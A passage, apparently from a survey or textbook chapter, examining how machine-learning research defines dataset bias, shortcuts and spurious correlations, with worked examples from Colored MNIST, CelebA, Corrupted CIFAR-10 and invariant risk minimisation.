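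Other wordings define the categories by correlation. Ahn, Kim and Yun (2022), in *Mitigating Dataset Bias by Using Per-Sample Gradient*, call images bias-aligned if their bias attribute is highly correlated with the target attribute and bias-conflicting if it is weakly correlated. But correlation is a property of a whole dataset, and a single image has only one label and one attribute value. The definition could depend on whether the pair is common, whether it is more common than chance would predict, or whether the attribute value is a good clue to any label. These readings classify images differently, and under the last one, some images that contradict no pattern would count as bias-conflicting. Ahn and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that a strict division is not always possible in practice. They also describe almost all the women in CelebA as blond, but the true share in the training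 set is 24%. They probably confused it with the share of blond people who are women.

*Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, a survey by Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024), departs furthest from the joint table. Its formal definition describes a spurious attribute as "non-predictive" of the label. This cannot be literally true in the training set, because an attribute that is correlated with the label there also predicts it. In Waterbirds, for example, the background alone is enough to classify 95% of the training images. The survey also describes spurious correlations as coincidental or due to some external variable, and as liable to change when the data come from elsewhere. Both claims concern why the dependence exists and whether it will last, which counting training images cannot confirm.

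## Bias as an unintended rule that a network learns

The joint table of the coloured digits shows that a colour-only rule would score 99%, but it does not show whether a network trained on those digits uses colour or shape. Some researchers therefore define bias in terms of decision rules. A decision rule is a function that maps an image to a label, and every trained classifier implements one. Under this definition, a training set is biased if a rule that its designers did not intend can succeed on it. Someone has to decide which rules are intended, because image counts are not enough to determine this.

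### From all possible rules to the intended one

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) arranges decision rules in nested sets. The largest set contains every possible rule, most of them useless. Some of these rules classify the training images well. Of those, some also do well on new images from the same distribution, and a few keep working when the distribution changes. The paper defines a shortcut as a rule that does well on new images from the same distribution but fails when the distribution changes, whereas the intended solution does well in both cases.

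Five idealised rules for the coloured digits show where the boundaries fall:

| Rule | Training images | New images, same distribution | Unbiased evaluation set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answer 0 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Memorise every training image, guess otherwise | 100% | 10% | 10% |
| Colour only | 99% | 99% | 10% |
| Colour, plus 900 memorised exceptions | 100% | 99% | 10% |
| Shape | 100% | 100% | 100% |

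Ordinary testing on held-out images exposes the rule that memorises everything, but neither of the colour rules, which fail only on an evaluation set where classes and colours occur together in different proportions.

Geirhos and colleagues demonstrated the problem with a small network and images of a star or a moon. In training, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network easily classified new images with the same layout, but its accuracy fell to random guessing when location no longer matched the label, because it had learned to classify by location. At least two other rules, judging by shape and counting white pixels (the moons were smaller), would have worked equally well in training. Testing a network on images with the same layout cannot show which of the three rules it learned.

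A change of distribution exposes only some shortcuts. Counting pixels stops working if object size varies at random, but the location rule still succeeds, and the reverse happens if location varies at random. Whether a rule counts as a shortcut therefore depends on the researcher's tests, which depend on what the classifier is for. Geirhos and colleagues accept this, writing that the intended solution is "clearly in the eye of the beholder". They add that people usually cannot write down the intended solution to a complex problem, so they estimate it from examples.

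In one of their cases, a network detected pneumonia in X-ray scans from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible in the scan. Identifying the hospital helped it predict pneumonia because the disease was more common at some hospitals than at others. In terms of the joint table, the network inferred the attribute value $a$ and predicted $y$ largely from $P(y \mid a)$.

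A shortcut can also combine a bias attribute with information about the target. When the task is to predict hair color in CelebA, the best rule based on gender alone does no better than a rule that ignores the image, so it hardly counts as a solution. A network that misuses gender and still beats that rule must be combining gender with information about the hair.

### The definition in *Learning from Failure*

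Nam and colleagues gave a more formal definition in the same year. They describe an image $x$ by attributes $a_1, \dots, a_k$, where each $a_i$ takes its values from a set $\mathcal{A}_i$. Because some attributes may be latent, a dataset can be biased even though nobody has recorded the attribute responsible. One attribute, $a_t$, is the target, so the label is $y = a_t$. The set $\mathcal{F}_t$ contains the intended decision rules, meaning those that predict the target attribute correctly, and the goal of training is a predictor $f$ from that set. A dataset is biased if it meets two conditions:

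- (a) Another attribute $a_b$ is highly correlated with the label, so that $H(y \mid a_b) \approx 0$.
- (b) There is an unintended decision rule $g_b$, outside $\mathcal{F}_t$, that classifies $a_b$ correctly.

The attribute $a_b$ is then a bias attribute. An image is bias-aligned if $g_b$ classifies it correctly, and bias-conflicting if $g_b$ does not.

Condition (a) is the statistical dependence described in the previous section, measured by conditional entropy. Condition (b) requires the attribute to be visible in the image. A decision rule uses only the image, so an attribute that is not visible there, such as the weekday on which someone took the picture, cannot be the basis of an unintended rule, however well it predicts the label.

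The wording of the definition leaves a gap. A rule that classifies $a_b$ returns a colour, but deciding whether an image is aligned means comparing the rule's answer with a digit. Nam and colleagues' appendix contains the missing step, a one-to-one mapping $g$ from digits to colours. Reading the colour and applying the mapping backwards gives

$$g_b(x) = g^{-1}(a_b),$$

so an image is bias-aligned exactly when $a_b = g(a_t)$. For the coloured digits, this picks out the diagonal of the joint table. The mapping exists only if there are as many colours as digits, a condition that Nam and colleagues impose on their synthetic datasets.

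When the conflict ratio is zero, the colour-only rule makes no mistakes on the training set, so it would count as an intended rule in $\mathcal{F}_t$ if "correctly" referred only to the training images. Nam and colleagues avoid this in their example by requiring an intended rule to classify images *based on* the digit. Checking what a rule is based on requires testing it on images that break the pattern, such as a green 0. The definition of a biased dataset therefore depends on images that may not be in the dataset, much as Geirhos and colleagues' definition of a shortcut depends on a change of distribution.

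Neither condition involves a trained network. Condition (b) requires that an unintended rule exist, whether or not a network has learned it. Once $g_b$ is fixed, anyone who knows the attributes can sort the images without training a network. Nam and colleagues consider what a network learns only when they ask whether the bias does harm.

### Exchanging the target and the bias attribute

To find out, they trained networks on coloured digits with a conflict ratio of 1%, first with the digit as the label and colour as the bias attribute, then with the two swapped. They did the same with two versions of Corrupted CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in which each of the ten object classes usually appears with its own type of image corruption. The first version uses effects such as snow, fog and JPEG compression, and the second mostly uses noise and blur. They compared each network with one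 trained on unbiased data. The accuracies below are for the unbiased evaluation set, averaged over three runs.

| Dataset | Target | Bias attribute | Biased training set | Unbiased training set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | digit | colour | 50.34% | 96.41% |
| Colored MNIST | colour | digit | 99.97% | 100.00% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10, first version | object | corruption | 22.72% | 80.00% |
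| Corrupted CIFAR-10, first version | corruption | object | 98.34% | 99.62% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10, second version | object | corruption | 21.07% | 79.65% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10, second version | corruption | object | 98.64% | 99.80% |

The results are a serious problem for any purely statistical definition of bias. If ten digits and ten colours are equally common, $P(y \mid a)$ and $P(a \mid y)$ are both 99% along the diagonal of the table. Swapping the two attributes then leaves every measure of dependence unchanged, including directional ones. (MNIST digits are only roughly equally common, but the differences are much too small to matter here.) Yet the bias lowered the network's accuracy by 46 percentage points when the digit was the target and by 0.03 when colour was.

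Nam and colleagues call a bias *malignant* if a model trained on the biased dataset does worse on the unbiased evaluation set than one trained on a dataset without the bias. If it does no worse, the bias is *benign*, even though the dataset meets both of their conditions for bias. They explain the difference by how easy the attributes are to learn. Colour is easier to learn than digit shape, so a network trained to recognise digits relies on colour, but a network trained to recognise colours does not rely on shape.

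### The loss of aligned and conflicting images during training

Nam and colleagues also tracked the training loss separately for bias-aligned and bias-conflicting images. Under a malignant bias, the loss on the aligned images quickly fell towards zero. The loss on the conflicting images rose at first, and began to fall only when the loss on the aligned images was already close to zero. Under a benign bias, the two curves were almost indistinguishable.

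The loss of bias-conflicting images rises at first because the network gives their correct digits less probability as it learns the bias. An untrained network gives each of the ten digits a probability of about 0.1, so the cross-entropy loss of every image starts near $-\ln 0.1 \approx 2.3$. As the network learns to associate green with the digit 1, it assigns a green 0 a decreasing probability of being a 0. When that probability reaches 0.01, the loss of the image is 4.6. The average loss over all images still falls during this period.

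The network could achieve the later fall in loss by using shapes or by memorising the conflicting images one by one. Its accuracy of 44.83% on new conflicting images suggests that it does some of each. Nam and colleagues compare this order of events to earlier findings that networks trained on partly random labels fit the common patterns first and the random labels later.

These curves come from a few datasets and small networks, and the two phases are not always so distinct. *Complexity Matters* (2024) examined networks on data in which the complexity of the spurious feature and its correlation with the label could be set separately. The networks sometimes learned the spurious and core features in overlapping phases. Stronger correlations and simpler spurious features slowed the learning of the core features, and the networks retained the spurious features even after fully learning the core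 ones. They formed a separate subnetwork for each kind of feature. If this is typical, the phrase "the rule that a network learns" is too simple, because a network can learn both rules and its output can depend on both.

### An independent measure of ease

Nam and colleagues' explanation is nearly circular. They say that a bias is malignant if its attribute is easier to learn than the target, but their evidence about which attribute is easier comes mostly from networks trained on the biased data. Murali, Puli and colleagues (2023) measured difficulty separately in *Beyond Distribution Shift*, using *prediction depth*. At each layer of a network, they classify an image by comparing its internal representation with those of training images. The image's prediction depth is the earliest layer after which this classification no longer changes.

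Murali and colleagues used this measure to build images whose halves come from two different datasets. The bottom half determines the label, and the top half is a spurious feature that matches the label perfectly in training. Every pair of datasets therefore has a conflict ratio of zero, and the joint tables of label and bias attribute are all equally extreme. After training a ResNet-18, a standard image network, they blanked out the top half and measured accuracy on the bottom half alone.

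The accuracy was 98.95% with coats and dresses at the bottom (mean prediction depth 3.9) and photographs of aeroplanes and cars at the top (6.8). It fell to 50.75%, about chance for two classes, when handwritten zeros and ones (2.2) replaced the photographs. Accuracy on complete pictures was above 99% in both cases, so an ordinary test would not have revealed the difference. On the first measure, all three pairs with a harder top half stayed above 98%. Of the three with an easier top half, two fell to about 50%, and the third averaged 68.78% but varied widely between runs.

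This is good evidence that relative difficulty matters, and it shows that a network can learn the target without any bias-conflicting images in its training set. However, the test is milder than Nam and colleagues' evaluation, because a blank top half removes the spurious feature, whereas a bias-conflicting image has one that points to the wrong label. A network that used both halves could do well with the top half missing and still make mistakes when the halves disagreed.

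Murali and colleagues also define harm by difficulty instead of accuracy. Let $\Psi_{\mathcal{M}}(X, y)$ be the difficulty for model $\mathcal{M}$ of predicting the label $y$ from the input $X$ on the training distribution, and let $\mathrm{do}(s)$ stand for an intervention that breaks the link between the spurious feature $s$ and the label. The feature is harmful for that model if and only if

$$\Psi_{\mathcal{M}}(X, y) < \Psi_{\mathcal{M}}(X, y \mid \mathrm{do}(s)),$$

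that is, if the task becomes harder without the correlation. The model appears in the definition because the same feature can be harmful to one network and benign to another. In their example, the task is to separate even digits from odd ones. In the training set, every even digit has a white patch at the bottom left and every odd digit has one at the bottom right. An ordinary fully connected network learns to use the position of the patch. A Deep Sets network, which processes pieces of the image separately and ignores where they came from, cannot use the position, so the patch does it no harm.

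### Where the unbiased score comes from

Nam and colleagues' headline figures are accuracies on the unbiased evaluation set, so they include the tenth of that set that is bias-aligned. The accuracy on the conflicting images alone was 44.83% for digits at a conflict ratio of 1%. If the aligned accuracy is 100%, the overall accuracy should be

$$0.1 \times 100\% + 0.9 \times 44.83\% \approx 50.3\%,$$

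which matches the reported 50.34%. The same calculation in reverse gives the aligned accuracy that each pair of reported scores implies. These implied values are arithmetic, not figures that Nam and colleagues published.

| Conflict ratio | Colored MNIST: unbiased | Conflicting | Aligned (implied) | Corrupted CIFAR-10, first version: unbiased | Conflicting | Aligned (implied) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
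| 5% | 77.63% | 75.17% | 99.8% | 45.24% | 39.42% | 97.6% |
| 2% | 62.29% | 58.13% | 99.7% | 30.21% | 22.65% | 98.3% |
| 1% | 50.34% | 44.83% | 99.9% | 22.72% | 14.24% | 99.0% |
| 0.5% | 35.34% | 28.15% | 100.1% | 17.93% | 10.50% | 84.8% |

One value is slightly above 100% because of rounding. In nearly every row, the aligned images contribute about ten percentage points to the unbiased score, whatever the network has learned about the target. This matters most when the score is low. On Corrupted CIFAR-10 at a conflict ratio of 1%, those ten points make up more than two fifths of the unbiased score of 22.72%, and a network that classified images only by their corruption would score 10%.

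The accuracies on conflicting images also show that standard training did not produce a purely colour-based rule, which would score 0% on those images. Nam and colleagues likewise conclude that the standard network partly learns the target. They contrast it with a second network that they deliberately train to be as biased as possible, as part of their debiasing method. This network performs close to random guessing on the conflicting images, and they conclude that it uses only the bias attribute. But a network that used only colour should score below the 10% expected from random guessing among ten digits.

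Some of the published figures are inconsistent. The 21.07% for the second version of Corrupted CIFAR-10 in the swap experiment appears elsewhere in the paper as 20.71%. The higher figure is impossible because, with an accuracy of 12.11% on conflicting images, it would require an accuracy of nearly 102% on aligned images. At a conflict ratio of 0.5%, the implied accuracy on aligned images drops to about 84% or 85% for both versions, although these images should be no harder when there are fewer conflicting ones.

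The problem is worse in an experiment that varies the severity of the corruption and keeps the conflict ratio at 1%. Over the four levels tested, accuracy fell from 35.37% to 22.72% on the unbiased set and from 44.23% to 14.24% on conflicting images. The two figures for the first level cannot both be right, since they imply a negative accuracy on the aligned images. Both accuracies fall steadily, as expected if networks learn a bias because it is easy to recognise and if more severe corruption is easier to recognise. But severe corruption also hides the object, which makes the target harder to recognise, so the experiment cannot separate the two effects.

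### When a bias counts as benign

The definition of "benign" has no threshold. Taken literally, it requires that the bias cause no loss of accuracy. Colour recognition nearly meets this requirement, with 99.97% accuracy with the bias and 100% without it. Corruption recognition does not, although Nam and colleagues also count it as benign. The bias more than quadrupled the error rate on the first version of Corrupted CIFAR-10, from 0.38% to 1.66%, and raised it from 0.20% to 1.36% on the second. A drop of about one percentage point is small next to the 57 points lost when the target and bias attributes are swapped, but it might matter to someone who needs a reliable detector of image corruption.

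Bias can also raise accuracy. *Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations* (2024) reports that relatively small amounts of bias in the training set improved performance on a fair test set. It conjectures that the easy pattern helps the optimiser find a better solution, and that the correlation becomes harmful only when it overpowers the core features. Under Nam and colleagues' definition, a bias is benign if it helps or makes no difference.

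Judging whether a bias is malignant also requires a comparison dataset. For the coloured digits, a researcher can make one by colouring the same digits at random. This cannot be done with photographs, and Nam and colleagues made the comparison only for their synthetic datasets. The largest subset of the CelebA training set with four equal groups has $4 \times 1{,}387 = 5{,}548$ images, or 3.4% of the total. A network trained on so few images might do worse than one trained on the full set for lack of data, which could make a malignant bias look benign. Murali and colleagues' definition also requires a comparison dataset, since someone has to produce the data in which the correlation is broken.

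Whether a bias is malignant or benign also depends on the training procedure. A NeurIPS reviewer of Nam and colleagues' paper doubted the distinction for this reason, pointing out that a bias might change category with the number of images, the length of training, the learning rate or the architecture. The definition can accommodate this objection if "malignant" means malignant for a given model and training procedure, but then it no longer describes a dataset.

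Two papers can report the same conflict ratio on nominally the same benchmark and yet describe biases of very different severity. With standard training on Colored MNIST at a conflict ratio of 1%, Nam and colleagues obtained 50.34% accuracy, while Ahn and colleagues obtained 79.13% on their version of the dataset. Ahn and colleagues used a convolutional network instead of a fully connected one, and their training included random colour changes, which make colour a less reliable clue. The datasets also differed, so the 29-point gap has no single cause.

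Another reviewer of Nam and colleagues argued that "malignant" and "benign" really mean quickly learned and slowly learned, and that a quickly learned attribute is not always unwanted. Someone who wants a colour classifier would welcome a network that learns colour first. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* makes the similar point that if the task were to classify birds by habitat, the background would be the relevant feature and the bird's appearance the spurious one. Ease of learning therefore cannot identify the unintended rule, so someone still has to specify the target.

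### More than one unintended rule

Nam and colleagues' definition refers to a single unintended rule $g_b$, but even one bias attribute can support several. In CelebA, one gender-based rule is to label women blond and men not blond, and another is to label everybody not blond. These sort the images in the same way as the base-rate rule and the likeliest-label rule, respectively, so different groups count as conflicting under each. Nam and colleagues report that standard training reached 52.52% on CelebA's conflicting images when hair colour was the target, but they do not list the groups they counted as conflicting, which makes the figure hard to interpret. A classifier that always answered "not blond" would average 50% over the conflicting groups under the first rule (non-blond women and blond men) and score 0% under the second (all blond people).

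When a dataset has several bias attributes, a network can learn an unintended rule from each. Ahn and colleagues built Multi-bias MNIST, whose images each contain a digit, a letter, an item of clothing and a Japanese character, each with its own colour. The digit's shape is the target, and the other seven attributes each match it independently with the same probability. If that probability is 90%, each of the seven rules misclassifies 10% of the images, but 52% of the images conflict with at least one rule, since only $0.9^7 \approx 48\%$ are aligned under all seven. The conflict ratio therefore depends on whether conflicts are counted for each rule separately or for all the rules together. *Bias In, Bias Out?* uses the second method for a dataset with two background colours, and treats an image as conflicting if it conflicts with at least one of them.

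The choice of which bias attributes to consider also affects how biased a classifier appears. *Rethinking Post-hoc Debiasing of Large Pretrained Models* evaluated a simple classifier on UrbanCars, a set of car images with two bias attributes, the background and an accompanying object. The classifier's worst accuracy was 68.55% when only the background was considered, 65.32% when only the object was, and 38.71% when both were. A researcher who checked for only one of the two rules would have missed the lowest figure.

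*Rethinking Post-hoc Debiasing of Large Pretrained Models* defines bias-aligned and bias-conflicting images without a decision rule. An image is bias-aligned if its pair of label and attribute value follows the correlation in the training set, and bias-conflicting if the pair violates it. This definition avoids having to choose a decision rule, but it still requires a way to determine whether a pair follows a correlation, and the three statistical rules give different results for CelebA.

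### How attribute, shortcut and conflicting sample connect

The bias attribute is a property of the data, since colour predicts the digit in the training set whether or not anyone trains a network on it. A shortcut is a property of a model that has learned to rely on colour. Geirhos and colleagues make the same distinction between the shortcut opportunities in a dataset and the way a network combines features into a decision. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* likewise uses "shortcut" only when a model bases its decisions on a spurious correlation.

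Ahn and colleagues describe dataset bias more narrowly, as a problem that occurs when unintended attributes are both strongly correlated with the target and easier to learn. By that definition, the coloured digits are no longer biased once colour becomes the target, even though the images are the same. By Nam and colleagues' definition, the dataset is still biased, but the bias is benign. Their definition is clearer because it lets a researcher describe the data before deciding which network to train.

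Bias-conflicting samples show whether a network has learned the colour-only rule. On a red 0, the colour-only rule and the shape rule give the same answer, so a correct answer doesn't show which one the network used. On a green 0, the shape rule gives 0 and the colour-only rule gives 1, and any other answer fits neither rule. A single image proves little because a network can be right or wrong by chance, but the proportions of these answers over many bias-conflicting images indicate which rule the network follows.

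Accuracy on bias-conflicting images does not distinguish errors caused by the shortcut from ordinary mistakes. On the first version of Corrupted CIFAR-10, the network misclassified 85.76% of the conflicting images, but a network trained on unbiased data also misclassified 20% of its test images. Counting how often the wrong label is the one associated with the image's bias attribute in the training data would help to separate the two.

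With two classes, random guessing is right about 50% of the time, so an accuracy well below that on bias-conflicting images suggests that the network has learned a shortcut. Nam and colleagues found this in CelebA when they trained a network to detect heavy make-up, with gender as the bias attribute. The network classified only 33.75% of the conflicting images correctly.

Researchers can also test which cue a network relies on by making images in which two cues contradict each other, as Geirhos and colleagues recommend. For example, standard networks classify a picture of a cat with an elephant's skin texture as an elephant, which shows that texture outweighs shape in their decisions. To make such a picture, a researcher must already suspect which two cues to compare, and the result gives no information about other cues.

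## Bias as a relation that is non-causal, unstable or irrelevant to the task

Neither definition of bias explains why a classifier should be allowed to use shape but not colour. Swapping digits and colours leaves the statistics of the joint table unchanged, and a colour-only rule counts as unintended only because the designers had the shape rule in mind. The usual reasons for ruling out colour are that it does not cause the label, that its link to the label may not last, or that it is irrelevant to the task. All three seem to fit coloured digits, but they lead to different conclusions about bird habitats and chest X-rays.

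### Correlation without causation

In statistics, a correlation is spurious if it is not causal, because it arose by chance or because a third variable influences the other two. Bell and Wang (2026), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, compare this sense with how machine-learning researchers use the word. They cite a popular view that a correlation is causal if changing one variable also changes the other. The phase of the moon affects both the tides and the brightness of the night, so tides and moonlight are correlated, but altering the tide would not change the moonlight.

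The most principled argument against using colour to classify digits is that colour has no causal effect on the label. Repainting a red 0 green does not make it a 1, however strongly colour and label correlate in the training set. This argument holds for any network or test set. It also explains why the correlation can disappear, because the colours could have been assigned differently without changing any of the digits.

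But the direction of causation matters. In Nam and colleagues' recipe, the digit determines the probabilities of the colours, so changing the digit changes which colour is likely. By the test above, the correlation is causal, with colour as an effect of the label. One could reply that a classifier should use only the causes of a label, but this might rule out shape too. Someone decides to write a 3 before drawing it, so if the label records that decision, the shape on the paper is an effect of the label, just as the colour is.

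### Counterfactual invariance

Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, place the causal requirement on the predictor instead of the correlation. Let $x(a)$ be the image we would have seen if the bias attribute had been $a$ and everything else had stayed fixed. A predictor $f$ is counterfactually invariant to the attribute if

$$f(x(a)) = f(x(a')) \quad \text{for all values } a \text{ and } a',$$

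apart from cases that have probability zero. For a coloured digit, the counterfactual images are ten versions of the same drawing, one in each colour. The shape rule gives the same answer for all ten, and the colour-only rule gives ten different answers. Shape does not have to be a cause of the label for this to hold.

It can be hard to say what the counterfactual to a photograph would look like. Replacing the background of a Waterbirds image is easy because the birds are cut-outs. But in CelebA, the counterfactual to a portrait of a woman is the portrait that would exist if the person were a man. It might differ in make-up, hair length and even hair colour, which is the target. If gender influences who dyes their hair blond, part of the correlation between gender and blond hair in CelebA is causal and therefore not spurious in the statistical sense.

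Counterfactual invariance defines precisely what it means for a classifier to ignore an attribute such as colour, but someone must also decide beforehand which attribute the classifier should ignore. Veitch and colleagues describe this attribute as information that should not influence predictions, and they call the decision about which dependences are spurious "a problem-specific judgement".

Invariance can also reduce performance. Veitch and colleagues divide an input into a part that the attribute does not influence, a part that has no causal link to the label, and a part that is causally linked to both. In a coloured digit, the first part is the outline, the second is the ink colour, and the third is empty. A product review can contain the third part, because an enthusiastic reviewer may write a longer and more detailed review, which readers find more helpful. A predictor of helpfulness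 that is invariant to the reviewer's enthusiasm cannot use the extra detail, even if detail is a sign of helpfulness in every setting. Veitch and colleagues prove that, for this reason, the best invariant predictor does not always have the best worst-case performance.

Counterfactual tests help determine whether a model exploits a correlation in its training data. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) applied such a test to text classifiers. They used a language model to make small edits that removed a surface feature, such as a negation word, without altering the relation between two sentences. They then checked whether the classifier gave a lower probability to the label associated with that feature. Of ten features that predicted a label in the training data, the BERT classifier relied on nine and the RoBERTa classifier on six.

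### The causal direction between image and label

Most datasets do not contain two versions of the same scene, so researchers cannot check counterfactual invariance on them directly. Veitch and colleagues instead derive conditions that every invariant predictor must meet and that researchers can test on ordinary data if the attribute is recorded. The right condition depends on whether the label influences the image or the reverse.

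In the *anti-causal* case, the label influences the image, as when a disease changes an X-ray. If the digit determines the outline, and digit and colour are correlated, then outline and colour are also correlated. Among images of a single digit, this correlation vanishes. The output of an invariant predictor must therefore be independent of the attribute within each label:

$$f(X) \perp A \mid Y$$

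In the *causal* case, the image influences the label, as when readers vote on a review after reading it. If attribute and label are correlated because of a hidden common cause, the output must be independent of the attribute over the whole dataset:

$$f(X) \perp A$$

If the label and the attribute are correlated only because of how someone selected the examples, the within-label condition applies again, as long as the association is "purely spurious". Veitch and colleagues use this term when the rest of the input gives no further information about the label once the attribute and the part of the input it does not influence are known.

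Enforcing the wrong condition can make a classifier much less accurate. In the table of 90,000 coloured digits, a perfect shape rule meets the within-label condition because it answers 0 for every 0, whatever its colour. It violates the other condition, which requires a predictor to answer 0 equally often for every colour, because it answers 0 for 99% of the red images and 0.1% of the green ones. A predictor that met this second condition by giving each digit 10% of the time could be right about at most 11% of the red images, made up of 10% that it correctly labels 0 and the 1% that show other digits. The same limit holds for every colour, and no other mix of answers does better overall.

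Experiments by Veitch and colleagues support the theory, though they used only text. In one, they altered "the" and "a" in clothing reviews so that the altered words predicted the star rating, then trained classifiers with a penalty for violating one of the two conditions. The data are anti-causal because reviewers choose their words to explain their rating. When the alteration was reversed, the within-label penalty reduced the share of changed predictions to 1.4%, compared with 2.8% at best for the other penalty. On unaltered anti-causal reviews, using the wrong penalty made the classifier more sensitive to swapped adjectives than using no penalty did.

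Researchers disagree about whether image classification is causal or anti-causal. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) ends with a dialogue between two fictional students. One cites Bernhard Schölkopf's view that recognising handwritten digits is anti-causal, since the concept in the writer's mind causes the pixels. The other replies that people produce most image labels by looking at the pixels, so the image causes the label. For many datasets the direction does not affect the test, because the within-label condition applies to anti-causal data and also to annotated photographs if the correlation is purely spurious and comes from the selection of images. The direction matters when a hidden common cause links attribute and label.

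The images may not show that cause. *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (2020) starts from a Colored MNIST that it calls anti-causal and builds variants with different causal structures. In one, a common cause links colour and label, and in another, the correlation comes from selection. All three contain coloured digits, so a researcher with only the images and labels could not choose the right condition just by looking at them.

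### Stability across environments

Arjovsky and colleagues call a correlation spurious when we do not expect it to hold in the future as it held in the past, a criterion that does not require a causal diagram. A classifier trained on cows in green pastures and camels in deserts may fail on a cow on a beach, because the link between cows and grass depends on where people took the pictures. The share of cows in green pastures might be 80% in one country and 90% in another, while what makes a cow recognisable as a cow stays the same.

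This criterion identifies the practical problem with a spurious correlation, which is that the classifier will stop working when the correlation changes. It also allows researchers to look for instability in data, provided that they keep data from different sources apart. Researchers usually shuffle all their images together, which discards the information about which patterns vary between sources. Arjovsky and colleagues mention that the makers of MNIST, for example, mixed the digits of different writers so that the training and test sets would be alike. A single joint table has the same limitation, since it gives only the proportions in the pooled data.

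An *environment* $e$ is a condition of data collection, such as a place, a time or a camera, and each environment has its own distribution of images and labels. Let $R^e(f)$ be the expected loss of predictor $f$ in environment $e$. The aim is to find an $f$ that minimizes the largest of these losses over all environments, including those absent from training.

Arjovsky and colleagues split the predictor into a representation $\Phi$, which extracts features from the image, and a classifier $w$, which maps those features to a label. The representation yields an invariant predictor if a single classifier is optimal in every environment:

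$$w \in \arg\min_{\bar{w}} R^e(\bar{w} \circ \Phi) \quad \text{for all } e$$

For the usual loss functions, this means that an image with given features has the same expected label in every environment. Formally, $\mathbb{E}[Y^e \mid \Phi(X^e) = h]$ does not depend on $e$ for any feature value $h$ that occurs in all environments. How often each feature value occurs may still differ between environments.

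### Colored MNIST with two training environments

Arjovsky and colleagues tested the idea on a Colored MNIST that differs from Nam and colleagues' version in having two classes, two colours and deliberately wrong labels. They built it in three steps:

1. Digits 0 to 4 receive the preliminary label 0, and digits 5 to 9 receive 1.
2. A random 25% of the labels are flipped, which gives the final label.
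3. The image is red if the final label is 1 and green if it is 0, except that the colour is reversed with a probability of 20% in the first training environment, 10% in the second and 90% in the test environment.

The table below shows the probability that the final label is 1, given the information available to a classifier. The percentages are calculated from this recipe, assuming the classes are equally common.

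| What the classifier sees | First training environment | Second training environment | Test environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit from 5 to 9 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Red | 80% | 90% | 10% |
| Red digit from 5 to 9 | 92% | 96% | 25% |
| Green digit from 5 to 9 | 43% | 25% | 96% |

Only the first row is constant, so shape satisfies the definition of invariance, while colour alone and the combination of shape and colour do not. The two training environments are enough to show this, because the percentages in the last three rows differ between them.

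The wrong labels make colour a better predictor than shape in training. A colour-only rule is right for 85% of the pooled training images, assuming environments of equal size, and a shape-only rule for 75%. When colour and shape point to different labels, colour is more often right, so no rule based on both can beat 85%. In the earlier table of ten digits and ten colours, the shape rule had an advantage of one percentage point. Here, even a network with unlimited data and no preference for easy features would rely on colour, because doing so minimises the number of errors.

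Arjovsky and colleagues trained small networks on this dataset, some in the standard way and some with a penalty that encourages invariance. They compared these networks with one that was given the digits in greyscale. The values in the rows for ideal rules are again calculated arithmetically.

| Model or rule | Accuracy in training environments | Accuracy in test environment |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 87.4% | 17.1% |
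| Invariant risk minimisation | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Standard training, greyscale digits | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Ideal colour-only rule | 85% | 10% |
| Ideal shape-only rule | 75% | 75% |

Standard training gave results close to those of the colour-only rule. Its training accuracy was higher than the 85% achievable from shape and colour, which suggests that the network also memorised some of the exceptions. With the penalty, the network reached most of the greyscale network's accuracy, although the training procedure did not specify that colour was the problem.

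The result depends on the 20% and 10% being different. If colour had been reversed for 15% of the images in both training environments, it would have been as stable as shape, and the training data would have contained no evidence that it was unstable. Calling colour unstable would then require a prediction about future environments.

Researchers must also choose which future environments to consider. Arjovsky and colleagues assume a causal model and allow any intervention that does not change the label's average response to its direct causes and keeps the label's noise within limits. Under that assumption, they state, a predictor must use only the direct causes of the label to be invariant across all environments. This would exclude a digit's shape if the shape is an effect of the writer's decision about which digit to write. Veitch and colleagues keep the causal relations fixed and let only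 the non-causal link between attribute and label vary, so an invariant predictor can still use effects of the label. The same image feature can therefore be allowed under one theory and excluded under the other, although both aim at stability.

### Objections to the training method

Finding a representation that meets the definition exactly is a difficult optimisation problem. Arjovsky and colleagues replaced it with a simpler one, IRMv1, which fixes the classifier at $w = 1$ and adds a penalty to the training loss:

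$$\min_{\Phi} \sum_{e} \Big( R^e(\Phi) + \lambda \,\big\|\nabla_{w \mid w=1.0}\, R^e(w \cdot \Phi)\big\|^2 \Big)$$

The penalty is zero in an environment if scaling the network's output slightly up or down would not reduce the loss there. The parameter $\lambda$ weights the penalty relative to accuracy. But a predictor can have zero penalty in every environment without being invariant.

Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, showed that the difference between the full definition and its simplified version matters even for inputs of two bits, one for shape and one for colour. They made 10% of the labels wrong and reversed the colour in 20% of cases in one training environment and 25% in the other. In a test environment where colour was reversed in 90% of cases, standard training had a squared-error loss of 0.28, and the predictor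 that met the full definition had 0.18. The simplified version, which requires only the scale of the output to be optimal, had 0.38, so the example is a clear failure of the simplification but is not evidence against the definition. All three predictors gave the same yes-or-no answers and differed only in their confidence.

Two of their other objections apply even to the full method. Several predictors may be invariant, and choosing the one with the lowest training loss can select one that performs worse elsewhere. The method is also fragile with finite samples, because a predictor that is invariant across the underlying distributions may not look invariant in a particular sample.

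Kamath and colleagues also describe a case, constructed by Rosenfeld and colleagues, in which a near-optimal solution to IRMv1 did no better than standard training in distant environments. They also cite Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, who found that standard training with current networks and data augmentation matched the best methods for handling new environments. *Robust Classification under Class-Dependent Domain Shift* (2020) likewise reports that the original code for invariant risk minimisation did no better than standard training on another coloured MNIST, where each label had two colours. That failure may come from the data, because if no two labels shared a colour, colour identified the label in every environment and was itself invariant.

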